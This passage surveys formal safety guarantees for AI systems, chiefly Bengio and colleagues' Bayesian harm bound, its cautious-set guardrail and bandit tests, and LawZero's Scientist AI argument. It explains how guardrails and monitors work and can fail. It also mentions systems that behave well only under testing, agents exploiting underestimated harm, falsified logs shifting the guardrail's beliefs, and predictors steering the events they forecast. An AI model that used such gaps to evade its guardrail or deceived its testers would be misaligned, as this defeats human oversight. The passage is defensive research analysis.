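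Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that this works for a broad class of requirements if the rewards are suitable. The controller must meet the requirement with probability 1, and the expected time until it makes progress must have a common upper limit. They tested the idea on a 20 × 20 grid with slippery floors, using one satisfactory and one unsatisfactory controller for each of eight requirements. All eight satisfactory controllers passed the certificate check and the others failed, in agreement with PRISM. But they calculated these value functions exactly, and left neural approximations and continuous states for future work. The method also cannot certify that a risk is below, say, 1%, because it covers only requirements that hold with probability 1.

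The requirements in that experiment include *temporal properties*, which concern the order and repetition of events. For example, a robot may have to keep returning to its charger, or every alarm may have to lead to a shutdown. Earlier types of certificate for such properties might not exist even when the property held. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (Kura and Unno, 2025) presents a type that always exists if the property holds with probability 1. However, this type is hard to construct automatically because it assigns a probability distribution to each state.

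*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) achieves the same completeness with certificates that assign ordinary numbers. It breaks a temporal property into simpler claims about reaching certain regions and staying in them. In one example, a casino lends money to gamblers. A gambler's coin is fair except while they are in debt, when it is biased against them. If the chance of winning while in debt is 0.4, a gambler who owes $1 gets out of debt with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, by the same formula as for the random walk. Each spell of debt therefore has at least a one-in-three chance of being permanent. Since the fair coin always leads back into debt eventually, the gambler is certain to end up permanently in debt.

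For properties that hold with a probability below 1, the certificates can come as close to the true probability as desired. These results cover systems whose states can form an infinite list, such as whole-dollar amounts, but not systems with continuous states. They guarantee that a certificate exists, but an algorithm may still fail to find it.

### Learning a proof and learning a model

If a certificate V passes a correct check, the bound holds in the stated model, even if the network that proposed V was trained carelessly or designed to mislead. Anyone relying on the bound still has to trust the verifier, the equations of motion and any Lipschitz constant supplied with them.

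A learned world model cannot be checked as thoroughly as a certificate. As Žikelić and colleagues note, models are usually imperfect approximations that engineers obtain from observed data, and a neural network can also learn the equations of motion. A verifier would have to compare such a model with the real system in every state, but it has no formula for the real system to search, only a limited number of observations from the states the system visits.

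Observations can still reveal that a certificate has failed. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that watches a system in use and bets that V will rise. If V does not rise in expectation, the monitor cannot expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance that its wealth ever reaches 20 times the initial amount is at most 5%. The monitor raises an alarm if its wealth reaches that level. This tests the certificate instead of the whole model, so errors in the model do not matter if V still falls in expectation.

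Such evidence can take a long time to collect. For the random walk, suppose the monitor multiplies its wealth by 1.125 after each step up and by about 0.917 after each step down. These bets are fair if the probability of a step up is 0.4, and they are the best available if it is 0.45. Even when it is 0.45, the monitor takes about 580 steps on average to raise an alarm, while the walks that reach harm take about 50 on average.

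In experiments, Giacobbe and colleagues weakened one controller by 5%, so that it violated the certificate condition at every step, and each of their three monitors missed the problem in more than half of 50 runs. When they weakened it by 20%, all three monitors detected the violation in every run. They also tested 16 learned controllers and certificates from Badings and colleagues under altered dynamics. The most sensitive monitor raised an alarm in 43% of those runs when it tested whether V rose in expectation. An alarm is strong evidence that the certificate no longer holds, but a long period without one may only mean that the violation is small or that the system has not yet reached the states where it occurs.

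## The Bayesian bound on harm of Bengio and colleagues

A supermartingale certificate proves a bound in one stated model, and the engineers may have picked the wrong one. Averaging over many theories avoids relying on a single model, but the average can hide a minority theory that happens to be true. Suppose the data leave three theories, with posteriors of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. A proposed action causes harm with probability 0.001 on the first, 0.01 on the second and 0.6 on the third. The posterior predictive probability of harm is

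0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.0078

so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 allows the action. If the third theory is true, the action will probably cause harm, and the average is about 77 times too low.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a more cautious number that is at least as high as the risk under whichever theory is true. They assume that an *oracle* can supply the exact posterior of every theory and the probability of harm under each, and they ask what a guardrail could do with this information. The guardrail would recalculate its number for each proposed action, because a dangerous system may recognise the tests before its release and behave well during them, as Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024).

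### Independent data

The simpler result, Proposition 3.3, assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), like repeated rolls of one die. It also assumes a finite or infinite list of distinct theories that includes the true theory, τ*, with a prior above zero. Under these conditions, a 1949 theorem by the mathematician J. L. Doob implies that the posterior of τ* tends to 1 as data accumulate. From some point on, τ* therefore has the highest posterior.

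The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, P(τ | D) P_τ(H). Call this *cautious theory* τ̃. Once τ* has the highest posterior,

P(τ* | D) P_τ̃(H) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) P_τ̃(H) ≥ P(τ* | D) P_τ*(H)

The left inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior than τ*, and the right one holds because no theory has a larger product than τ̃. Dividing by P(τ* | D) shows that the true risk, P_τ*(H), is at most P_τ̃(H). In the three-theory example the products are 0.0009, 0.0009 and 0.006, so the third theory is the cautious one. The guardrail uses that theory's probability of harm, 0.6, and blocks the action.

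The theorem does not give the number of observations this takes, and we cannot tell from the data whether there have been enough. Until there have been, the rule can be less cautious than a plain average. If the three posteriors were 0.909, 0.09 and 0.001, the first theory would have the largest product. The guardrail would then use a risk of 0.001, while the average would be 0.0024.

### Arbitrary sequences of data

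An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The paper's other results therefore use theories that assign probabilities to whole sequences of observations. The posterior probability of the true theory no longer has to approach 1, because two theories may make the same predictions about everything observed so far but different predictions about an action that nobody has tried.

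According to Proposition 4.2, however, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory τ* never drops below δ times its prior. For example, if the prior is 0.2 and δ is 0.05, the posterior stays at or above 0.01 forever in at least 95% of the histories that τ* could produce.

The proof tracks the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability. Suppose a coin is fair, and the only rival theory is that it lands heads 90% of the time. Both theories start at 0.5, so the inverse for the true theory is 2. After a head, the true theory's posterior falls to 0.25/0.70, or about 0.357, and the inverse rises to 2.8. After a tail, the posterior rises to 0.25/0.30, or about 0.833, and the inverse falls to 1.2. Since the coin is fair, the expected inverse after one flip is (2.8 + 1.2)/2 = 2, the same as before the flip.

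The same holds in general. Let q(z) be the probability of the next observation z averaged over all theories, weighted by their posteriors. By Bayes' rule, observing z multiplies the inverse posterior of the true theory τ* by q(z)/P_τ*(z). To take the expectation, we multiply by P_τ*(z) and sum over z. The factor P_τ*(z) cancels, which leaves the sum of q(z) over the observations that are possible under τ*. This sum is at most 1, so the inverse posterior is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ.

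No better limit holds in general. Suppose there are only two theories, and the first observation is a 1 with probability 0.05 under the true theory and probability 1 under the other. If the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and a 1 comes up, its posterior drops to about 0.0055 and stays there, because the two theories agree about everything afterwards.

### The weak bound and the cautious set

Proposition 4.3 turns this limit into a bound on harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every possible action,

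P_τ*(H) ≤ max P(τ | D) P_τ(H) / (δ P(τ*))

where the maximum runs over all theories τ. The product for the true theory can't exceed the largest product, and its posterior is at least δ P(τ*), so dividing one by the other gives the bound.

Suppose the three theories in the example have equal priors of 1/3. The largest product is 0.006. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.006/(0.05/3) = 0.36. With δ = 0.01, it is 1.8, which is useless, since every probability is at most 1. The weak bound exceeds 1 whenever the largest product is greater than δ P(τ*).

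Bengio and colleagues get a tighter bound by ignoring theories with too little weight. They rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total, meaning its own posterior plus those of all theories ranked above it. In the example, the first theory always stays. The second has 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091, of its running total, and the third has 0.01. The guardrail then uses the highest harm probability among the theories in this cautious set:

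| α | Theories in the set | Figure the guardrail uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | First and second | 0.01 |
| 0.005 | All three | 0.6 |

If α is below δ P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory τ* belongs to the set at every step (Proposition 4.4), because its posterior stays at or above δ P(τ*), which is more than α, and the running total never exceeds 1. The highest harm probability in the set is then at least the true one (Proposition 4.5). Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) had already proved essentially the same result about the set of likely models of a human demonstrator.

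The set is always finite, even if the list of theories is infinite. Its lowest-ranked member has at least a fraction α of the set's total weight, and every other member has at least as much, so the set has at most 1/α members. With α = 0.005, the maximum is 200, or 21 if the top theory has a posterior of 0.9.

### The unknown prior of the truth

To choose α, the designers need to know the prior of the true theory, but they don't know which theory is true. The true theory τ* stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/P(τ*). If each theory has a prior of 1/3, this bound is 85% for α = 0.05 and 98.5% for α = 0.005. Raising the bound to 98.5% also raises the guardrail's figure from 0.01 to 0.6.

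These percentages are confidence levels. Each is the share of possible histories, given that τ* produces them, in which the bound holds throughout, not a degree of belief about the history that actually occurred. At 95% confidence, a permissible α such as 0.016 excludes the third theory, because the posterior of a true theory with a prior of 1/3 would fall as low as 0.01 in at most 3% of histories. But given the present data, a Bayesian reasoner still gives that theory a 1% chance of being true, and if it is true, the risk is 0.6.

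The bound also covers one action at a time. If the guardrail blocks every action for which the figure exceeds C, the probability of any harm over n actions is at most

δ + nC

under the true theory. The δ allows for histories in which the bound fails, and each action adds at most C in the others. With δ = 0.05, C = 0.001 and 25 actions, the total is 0.075. This has the form of a proved bound, except that it concerns an unknown true theory instead of a model that engineers have written down. It also shows that a lower C is not enough by itself. An overall risk below 1% requires δ below 0.01, and so a smaller α and a larger cautious set.

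The difficulty becomes severe when the list of theories is long. Suppose the prior halves with every bit needed to state a theory, and the truth takes 100 bits, which is very short for a theory of anything complicated. Its prior is then about 8 × 10^(−31), and with δ = 0.05, α has to be below 4 × 10^(−32). A rival theory might agree with the truth except for a clause saying that the proposed action will end in disaster. If the clause takes 50 bits, the rival has about 10^(−15) times the posterior of the truth. That is negligible in an average, but if the data have ruled out most other theories, it is far more than enough to put the rival in the cautious set. The guardrail then blocks the action, however harmless it is, and would block any other action that such a clause can describe. More data help only if they bear on the clause, because the rival fits everything else as well as the truth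 does.

Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem. The first open problem they list is how to avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it, since simple theories that fit even an arbitrarily large dataset may wrongly predict harm. Designers could raise α until the guardrail became useful, but they would then be relying on their judgement about which theories to ignore, and the theorem would no longer support the result.

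### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a bandit problem small enough for a computer to calculate the posteriors exactly. A *bandit*, named after slot machines, is a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several arms and receives a random reward. This one had ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features that the agent could see. A hidden list marked some of the features as valuable. An arm's average reward was the number of valuable features it had, and its rewards varied around this average with a variance of 1. Each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible hidden lists was a theory. The agent started with equal weights on all the theories, updated the weights after each reward, and tended to choose arms with higher expected rewards.

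Harm was defined as a reward above the best arm's average reward, which made the bandit explode and ended the episode. Each use of the best arm therefore had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, so seeking reward drew the agent towards danger. An episode also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejected every arm.

One guardrail used the posterior average, one used the cautious theory from the i.i.d. result, and one used the cautious set, with various values of α. For comparison, a "cheating" guardrail used the harm probability under the true theory. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for different values of the rejection threshold C. The table shows the pattern they found.

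| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory ("cheating") | None at low C, moderately frequent at C = 0.1 | Somewhat higher than with the average at larger C |
| Posterior average | None at low C, slightly more than with the true theory at larger C | Somewhat lower than with the true theory at larger C |
| Cautious set, α near 1 | Frequent and early | Low |
| Cautious set, middling α | Similar to the average | Similar to the average |
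| Cautious set, α near 0 | Few, even at larger C | Low |
| Cautious theory | Few | Low |

Even knowing each arm's exact risk did not prevent deaths at C = 0.1, because small risks add up. An agent that took a 10% risk at each of 25 steps would die with probability 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. The cautious theory still erred on the side of caution, although it had no guarantee in this experiment because the data were not i.i.d. and different hidden lists could amount to the same theory.

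The cautious set did no better than the plain average at its middling settings, and its extreme settings gave up most of the reward. This is weaker evidence against the idea than it seems, because the experimenters drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, and averaging works best when the prior is right in this way. The cautious set is meant for cases where the prior or the data make the truth look improbable, and the experiment did not single out those cases. An experiment with a deliberately poor prior would better test whether the extra caution is worth the lost reward.

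Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the cautious set's figure was at least as high as the true risk. They ran another 10,000 episodes in which the agent chose arms at random and neither guardrails nor explosions interfered. With a prior of 1/1,024 for each list, the theorem guarantees 95% confidence only if α is below about 0.00005, and it gives no guarantee once α is above about 0.001. For large α, the figure was high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees. But this was because of the safer arms, and the figure was usually too low for the most dangerous arm, whose true risk was always 0.5.

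A guardrail's overall success rate can therefore be misleading. An agent seeking reward will favour the dangerous arm, so a guardrail that is right about nine safe arms but wrong about that one may provide very little protection.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem requires the true theory to be on the list, with a prior above zero. Without this assumption, the posterior may never settle. In the paper's example, the coin is fair and the only two theories have opposite biases, so the posterior swings for ever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. When the assumption fails, the cautious set contains only false theories, and their highest harm probability may be unrelated to the real risk. At the waterworks, for example, no setting of α makes the bound account for the night-shift worker if no theory on the list includes one.

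The list also has to be countable, which means that one could number the theories 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the theories were instead all possible failure rates of a valve between 0 and 1, with the prior spread evenly, each exact rate would have a prior of 0. The guarantee that the posterior stays above δ times the prior would then give a lower bound of 0, which is true of any probability. Theories written as text or computer programs are countable because each one is a finite string of symbols. But a real failure rate may have no finite description, in which case the list contains only close approximations to it.

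A nearly correct theory can support a guarantee for a limited time, provided it is also nearly correct about harm. Suppose the list includes a theory that assigns each new observation at least 1/1.001 times its true probability. Over n observations, the true probability of any set of histories is then at most 1.001^n times its probability under this theory. The probability that the theory's posterior falls below δ times its prior within n observations is therefore at most 1.001^n × δ. With δ = 0.01, this bound is about 2.7% after 1,000 observations, but by 5,000 it exceeds 1, so it no longer guarantees anything. The guarantee weakens with n in a similar way to the factor (1 − ε)^n that Dalrymple and colleagues apply to proofs about imperfect world models.

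The remaining assumption is that the oracle is available, but computing exact posteriors is infeasible for a model of the open world. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, co-author Matt MacDermott (2024) anticipated the objection that building the oracle is the hard part and agreed with it. He described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than "a formal proof of safety".

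### From the theorem to a working guardrail

Five of the six open problems Bengio lists, all except overcaution, concern the gap between the oracle and anything engineers could build. One is how to estimate the posteriors efficiently, which Bengio proposes to do with a trained neural network.

Even with good posteriors, the guardrail would still have to find the most alarming theory that is plausible enough to count. Random sampling is a poor way to do this. A sample of 100 theories drawn according to their posteriors would miss the third theory in the example, which has a posterior of 0.01, about 37% of the time. It would almost never include a theory with a posterior of one in a billion. Bengio suggests using optimisation methods to steer sampling towards plausible, alarming theories. His paper with Cohen and colleagues notes that approximating the cautious set is much harder than approximating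 the posterior alone, so the tighter bound requires more computation.

Complete theories of the world may also be too large to handle. People can worry about a risky decision without one. They think of what could go wrong, such as a sensor that reads low after rain, and leave out everything irrelevant. Bengio would like bounds that work with such partial explanations. The proofs for the cautious set compare complete theories, so they do not directly show how much weight a partial explanation should get.

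The theorem treats "harm" as a yes-or-no variable to which every theory assigns a probability, but people would state a safety requirement in ordinary language. For the waterworks, "harm" might mean that chlorine exceeds the legal limit, or that somebody falls ill. Bengio proposes a distribution over formal interpretations of the requirement, so that the guardrail can guard against uncertainty about its meaning as well as about the world. This adds another source of overcaution, since almost any action is harmful under some interpretation. It also works only if the distribution gives the intended interpretation a reasonable probability.

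The last problem Bengio and colleagues raise is error in the trained estimator. Random errors might call for a safety margin, but an agent that proposes many actions may find the ones for which the estimate of harm is too low. The guardrail would then err more often on the agent's proposals than on a random sample of actions, much as the cautious set did worse on the dangerous arm than on the others.

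### Tampering with the records

Suppose the oracle learns about past harm at the waterworks from a log. Under the intended theory, H means that chlorine exceeded the limit, while under a rival theory, H means that the log shows chlorine above the limit. As long as the log is accurate, the two theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. If someone then falsifies the log to hide an overdose, only the rival theory predicts the entry correctly. Bayes' rule therefore shifts weight to the rival theory, under which an unrecorded overdose does not count as harm.

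The theorem does not prevent this, because its guarantee applies to the theory that generates the data, which is the rival theory once the log is false. Bengio and colleagues therefore focus on the first act of tampering. Until then, a small enough α keeps the intended theory in the cautious set with high probability. If tampering itself counts as harm under that theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt, and the records stay accurate for the next decision.

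One successful falsification may be enough to break this defence by pushing the intended theory out of the set. The defence also depends on the priors. If the intended theory takes 20 more bits to state than the rival, and each bit halves the prior, it has about a millionth of the rival's weight, and α has to be smaller than that fraction. MacDermott connects estimating harm to the wider unsolved problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer.

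### The charge of circularity

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* (2026), an unsigned note submitted to the forum LessWrong, accepts the mathematics but argues that the guarantee is circular because it assumes that the list contains the true theory. According to the note, confirming this would require checking that the system's world model is adequate for everything relevant to harm, and a working guarantee was supposed to make that check unnecessary. LessWrong automatically rejected the note under its rule against text written with the help of language models, but the argument still deserves an answer.

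The objection is partly right. The theorem cannot establish that the true theory is on the list, and a guardrail whose list omits it may give no warning. But the note goes too far in equating this assumption with having an adequate world model. The Bayesian bound requires only that one theory on a possibly infinite list be right, and nobody has to know which. This is a weaker requirement than that of a proof about a hand-written model, which needs that particular model to be right in the relevant respects. Designers can also make it easier to meet by lengthening the list. The note also says there is no fallback if the assumption fails, but a close enough approximation does give some protection for a while.

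The 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues comes closest to a reply, though it does not address the note itself. It still requires at least one of the causal models considered to be correct. Bengio and colleagues support this requirement by noting how general the system's means of expressing models are, since it can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of unlimited length. By the Church–Turing thesis, the widely held view that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation, the system should be able to express every known scientific model. Their prior also gives every such model a weight above zero.

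A richer language makes it more plausible that the list contains the truth, but the truth's weight may still be extremely small, and the cautious set needs an even smaller α. The richer language also makes the guardrail harder to use, because it lets in more theories that predict disaster. The 2026 argument avoids choosing α by measuring harm under the posterior P_n instead of under the unknown truth. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether that posterior gives enough probability to the hazards that matter.

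## LawZero's 2026 safety argument for Scientist AI

A neural network trained to replace the oracle in the 2025 bound would make errors. Scattered errors would do limited damage, but the errors might also all serve one goal, such as getting a harmful plan approved by rating every step as safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio and colleagues published in June 2026 and revised in July, argues that training would very rarely produce a network with coordinated errors like these. In April, Bengio had summed up the idea to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, saying that building honesty into AI could make it safe.

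Half of the paper is an argument that training brings the network's output Q close to the exact posterior P_n. The other half is about the networks that training produces along the way or ends with.

### Claims and facts in the training data

Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, which is full of persuasion, ambition and error. Bengio and colleagues want Q to explain such text without imitating it. Before training, software therefore sorts every record into one of two kinds. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. Everything else is a *communication act*, which records that a named source said something at a given time and place. For example, the training data record only that the Flat Earth Society claimed the Earth constantly accelerates upward.

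Q treats the truth of a claim as a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity it has to estimate. Suppose a contractor reports that a valve at the waterworks passed inspection. A second model, the *Explainer*, proposes unobserved statements that might account for the report, and these must include the claim itself. Q then learns to assign the claim a probability that fits the report, the maintenance log and any later failures. Operators can ask whether the contractor would call the valve sound or whether it is sound, and the answers can differ.

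The software has to sort the records correctly, because Bayes' rule treats the factual ones as certain. If it writes "the chlorine level was 0.4" instead of "the sensor displayed 0.4", it rules out the possibility that the sensor was reading low at that moment, and no later evidence can restore it. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, and recommend checking the data and being more cautious in safety-critical uses.

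Q also has to learn what factual statements mean in fields where its training data consists almost entirely of people's claims. Bengio and colleagues argue that it will, because one fact can explain many people's claims more compactly than a separate account of each speaker can. They present this as an assumption to test, for example by comparing Q's answers to "X is true" and "A said X".

### Training that ignores the effects of answers

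The training objective, J, is zero if Q equals P_n on every query and positive otherwise. Training must not reward Q for the effects of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. A predictor would have a similar incentive to make its forecasts come true if its training rewarded accuracy about events it could influence.

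Training therefore uses a fixed dataset. Engineers must not choose among saved versions of the network based on how each performed after release, but they may add later observations to the data for a new training run. Q can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, because predicting an effect doesn't require being rewarded for causing it.

Bengio and colleagues call this property *consequence-invariance* and also define it mathematically, using symmetries of the future. Suppose a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, and Q's published forecast sets the chance of moving up. Up and down are mirror images, so a consequence-invariant predictor that gives "up" a probability of 0.7 at −3 must give it 0.3 at 3. Such a predictor cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides of 0, because that would mean pushing upward at both −3 and 3. It can still steer the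 number towards 0, which is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues point out this gap. They prove that P_n is consequence-invariant, but a half-trained network may not be, so they require the property only of the training process. They concede that outsiders would find it hard to verify.

Publishing some forecasts can also make them true. If Q gives a high probability that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and the bank may fail as a result, so forecasts of 5% and 90% could each be accurate once published. The *scaffold*, the software around Q, must choose between them using explicit rules that people can audit, such as a rule to choose the safer forecast.

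### The guardrail rule

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it asks Q for the probability of harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It withholds the answer if

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α

where logit gives the log-odds and α is the allowance for one answer. Suppose the background risk, with the answer withheld, is one in a million, and α is ln 2, or about 0.69. Adding ln 2 to the log-odds doubles the odds, so the guardrail allows answers that raise the risk to just under two in a million. The same allowance permits a much larger absolute increase when the background risk is high. From 30%, doubling the odds leads to 46%.

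In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. Q assigns this a probability of 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing that figure would cause harm. If the background risk were 0.1%, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by about 6.1, so the scaffold would return "noprediction" instead.

The rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe. At a waterworks, withholding an answer about whether to chlorinate could leave bacteria in the water. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis and a cautious default action.

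The guardrail should use P_n but has only the estimate Q, so Bengio and colleagues add an error margin. For example, if Q is within 0.002 of P_n, then a Q below 0.008 guarantees that P_n is below 0.01. They expect the margin needed to shrink with more computing power, but give no formula for its size after a given amount of training.

Such a margin helps little with rare harms. Suppose P_n gives a risk of 2 in a million without the answer and 200 in a million with it, while Q gives 2 in a million both times. Q is within 0.0002 of P_n on both questions, but its log-odds stay the same when they should rise by ln 100, or about 4.6.

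Small increases can also accumulate. If the risk starts at one in a million, 20 answers that each almost double the odds could raise it to about 50%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second allowance, A_safe, for the whole deployment. It limits how far the system may raise the log-odds of harm compared with never answering.

### Theorem 5.26

A predictor is *dangerous* if its deployment, with the guardrail on, would exceed A_safe. Training involves chance, since the initial weights and the order of the data are partly random, so one training recipe could produce many different predictors. Theorem 5.26 bounds the share of these that are dangerous, at every step t of training:

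ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Here ν_t is the distribution of predictors after t steps. Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by grouping predictors into *loss bands*, each containing predictors with nearly the same value of J.

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within a band.

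The bands separate two effects of training. Almost all random networks have a high loss, and training moves them to bands with a lower loss. C_bad excludes that movement and measures only whether trained networks in a band are dangerous more often than random networks in the same band.

The proof starts within each band, where the dangerous share before training is at most R_shell and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The share after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in every band. The overall dangerous share is an average of these shares, weighted by how many trained predictors each band contains, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell. The theorem also requires that training never reaches a kind of predictor that had no chance of arising at the start.

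An invented example with three bands shows the calculation:

| Loss band | Dangerous share before training | Dangerous share after training | Trained predictors in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 10% |
| Medium | 0.0004 | 0.0020 | 30% |
| Low | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 60% |

R_shell is 0.0004. The dangerous share grows most in the medium band, by a factor of 5, so C_bad is 5 if no earlier step of training had a larger factor. The bound is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. The actual share is 0.1 × 0.0002 + 0.3 × 0.0020 + 0.6 × 0.0006, or about 0.001.

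A share of 0.002 would be far too high for a system meant to prevent catastrophes. If the background risk is one in a million and A_safe is ln 2, the risk with a non-dangerous predictor stays at or below about two in a million. But a 0.2% chance of getting a dangerous predictor could raise the risk by as much as 0.2 percentage points, which is a thousand times two in a million.

The inequality also holds when training goes badly. Suppose that in every band, one predictor in a million is dangerous before training and all are dangerous afterwards. Then C_bad is a million and the bound is 1, which is true but useless because no probability can exceed 1. The safety argument therefore depends on the reasons for thinking both factors are small.

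### Danger as judged by the posterior

The definition of a dangerous predictor uses probabilities from P_n rather than from the true process, P*. A predictor can therefore count as safe even if its answers lead to harm to which P_n assigned low probability.

At the waterworks, suppose the sensor theory is true, so the proposed dose has a 40% chance of causing an overdose, but the theory's posterior is only 0.001. The risk under P_n is about 0.0014, compared with 0.001 if the operators leave the chlorine alone. The log-odds rise by about 0.34, less than ln 2. A perfectly trained predictor would therefore allow the dose and would not count as dangerous under the theorem.

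The earlier bound used a set of cautious theories and was meant to cover the risk under the true theory. The 2026 argument drops that aim so that it can apply to a trained network. Bengio and colleagues leave out both the question of whether P_n assesses the hazards correctly and the possibility that somebody rigs the prior or the data so that P_n itself leads to harm.

Even when judged by P_n, each answer could pass the guardrail while the whole series exceeded A_safe. Bengio and colleagues therefore separately require that a guardrail using P_n itself would stay within A_safe. They say that developers must check or assume this for each kind of harm and each deployment. Developers could meet the condition by dividing A_safe among the answers. Sharing ln 2 equally among 20 answers would let each one raise the odds by about 3.5%, provided the individual effects add up to no more than the total.

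Without this condition, the theorem would be of little use. Predictors with almost no loss give nearly the same answers as P_n, so if P_n were clearly dangerous, most of them would be too, and R_shell would be close to 1.

### Proved and unproved steps

The paper labels its formal results as theorems and propositions, and its informal steps as claims, arguments and assumptions. The main steps have the following status:

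| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| P_n is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
| The dangerous share is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given a finite C_bad |
| R_shell is small | Argued, with a geometric calculation that needs further assumptions |
| C_bad is small | Argued from the lack of any reward for consequences |
| A guardrail using P_n stays within A_safe | Assumed, to be checked for each deployment |
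| Q converges to P_n on the queries it receives in use | Assumed |
| Q rarely gives a confident answer that P_n does not support | Proved, given convergence |

The last row refers to a property that Bengio and colleagues call *epistemic caution*. For example, Q fails at the 2% level if it gives a probability below 1% when P_n gives more than 2%. Failures near certainty have a matching definition. The share of queries with such failures tends to zero as training continues, but Q can still be badly overconfident on rare queries. A proposal for a new kind of dangerous action could well be one of them.

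A simpler result in the paper's appendix does not require C_bad to be small. It shows that the deployed system is safe in the limit of unlimited training if Q converges to P_n and a guardrail using P_n stays within A_safe. Theorem 5.26 is meant to cover networks with finite training.

### The rarity of dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would take many errors that fit together. They give the example of a chatbot for mental health that gradually harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation. Q acts as the guardrail and has to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all of them is

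0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000)

The theorem does not assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale. Errors in a neural network often have a common cause. Suppose one predictor in a million fails to recognize slow manipulation and rates every such turn as safe. Each of these predictors makes all 10,000 errors, so the dangerous share is at least one in a million, however many turns the harm requires. R_shell includes these predictors, so its true value could be much closer to 10^(−6) than to 10^(−20,000).

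The appendix uses a geometric argument instead of assuming independence. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each query. In the simplest case, all directions are equally likely within a loss band. Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions, of which 10 matter for a certain harm, and a dangerous predictor must have at least 5% of its squared error in those 10. Predictors have 1% there on average, and the appendix's formula gives an upper bound of about one in 900 million on the fraction that reach 5%. With 10,000 dimensions, of which 100 matter, the bound falls to about 10^(−90).

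The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If harm needed only 1% of the squared error to fall in the relevant dimensions, the formula would give no limit. Bengio and colleagues also warn that harmful errors may not be rare if they lie along "flat" directions, in which the loss barely changes. A blind spot for a rare kind of harm could be such an error, because few training queries would reveal it. Their design therefore gives safety-related queries a minimum weight in training.

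### How much training could add

Even a tiny R_shell would not be enough if training strongly favoured dangerous predictors. Reinforcement learning could favour them if the rewards depended on what happens after an answer, since any predictor that steered events towards the reward would do better. Bengio and colleagues rule out such rewards. Dangerous predictors could still happen to share some feature that training favours for other reasons, for example in their gradients or in the curvature of the loss around them.

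They suggest that researchers test this by comparing predictors with similar losses to see whether such features predict which ones behave dangerously on test tasks. If the features predict danger well, C_bad could be large.

C_bad can reasonably be expected to be smaller without rewards for consequences than with them, but it may still be large. A trained network is highly unusual even among networks with the same loss, because training is more likely to reach a given accuracy in some ways than in others. If R_shell were 10^(−20,000), C_bad could be astronomically large and a dangerous predictor would still be very unlikely. But if common blind spots raise R_shell to one in a million, a C_bad of 1,000 would allow one training run in a thousand to produce a dangerous predictor.

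### What experiments could settle

Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but they acknowledge that finding none would not certify it. For example, if researchers drew 10,000 predictors at random from one band and none was dangerous, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the dangerous share in that band was below about 0.03%. Multiplying that bound by a C_bad of 1,000 would still allow a dangerous share of about 30%.

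Even such a sample would be hard to obtain. R_shell concerns networks with random weights, hardly any of which have a loss as low as a trained network's. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy level. Researchers would also need P_n to tell which predictors were dangerous. Nobody can compute P_n for the open world, so they would have to use a stand-in, such as a toy problem with a known posterior.

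### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

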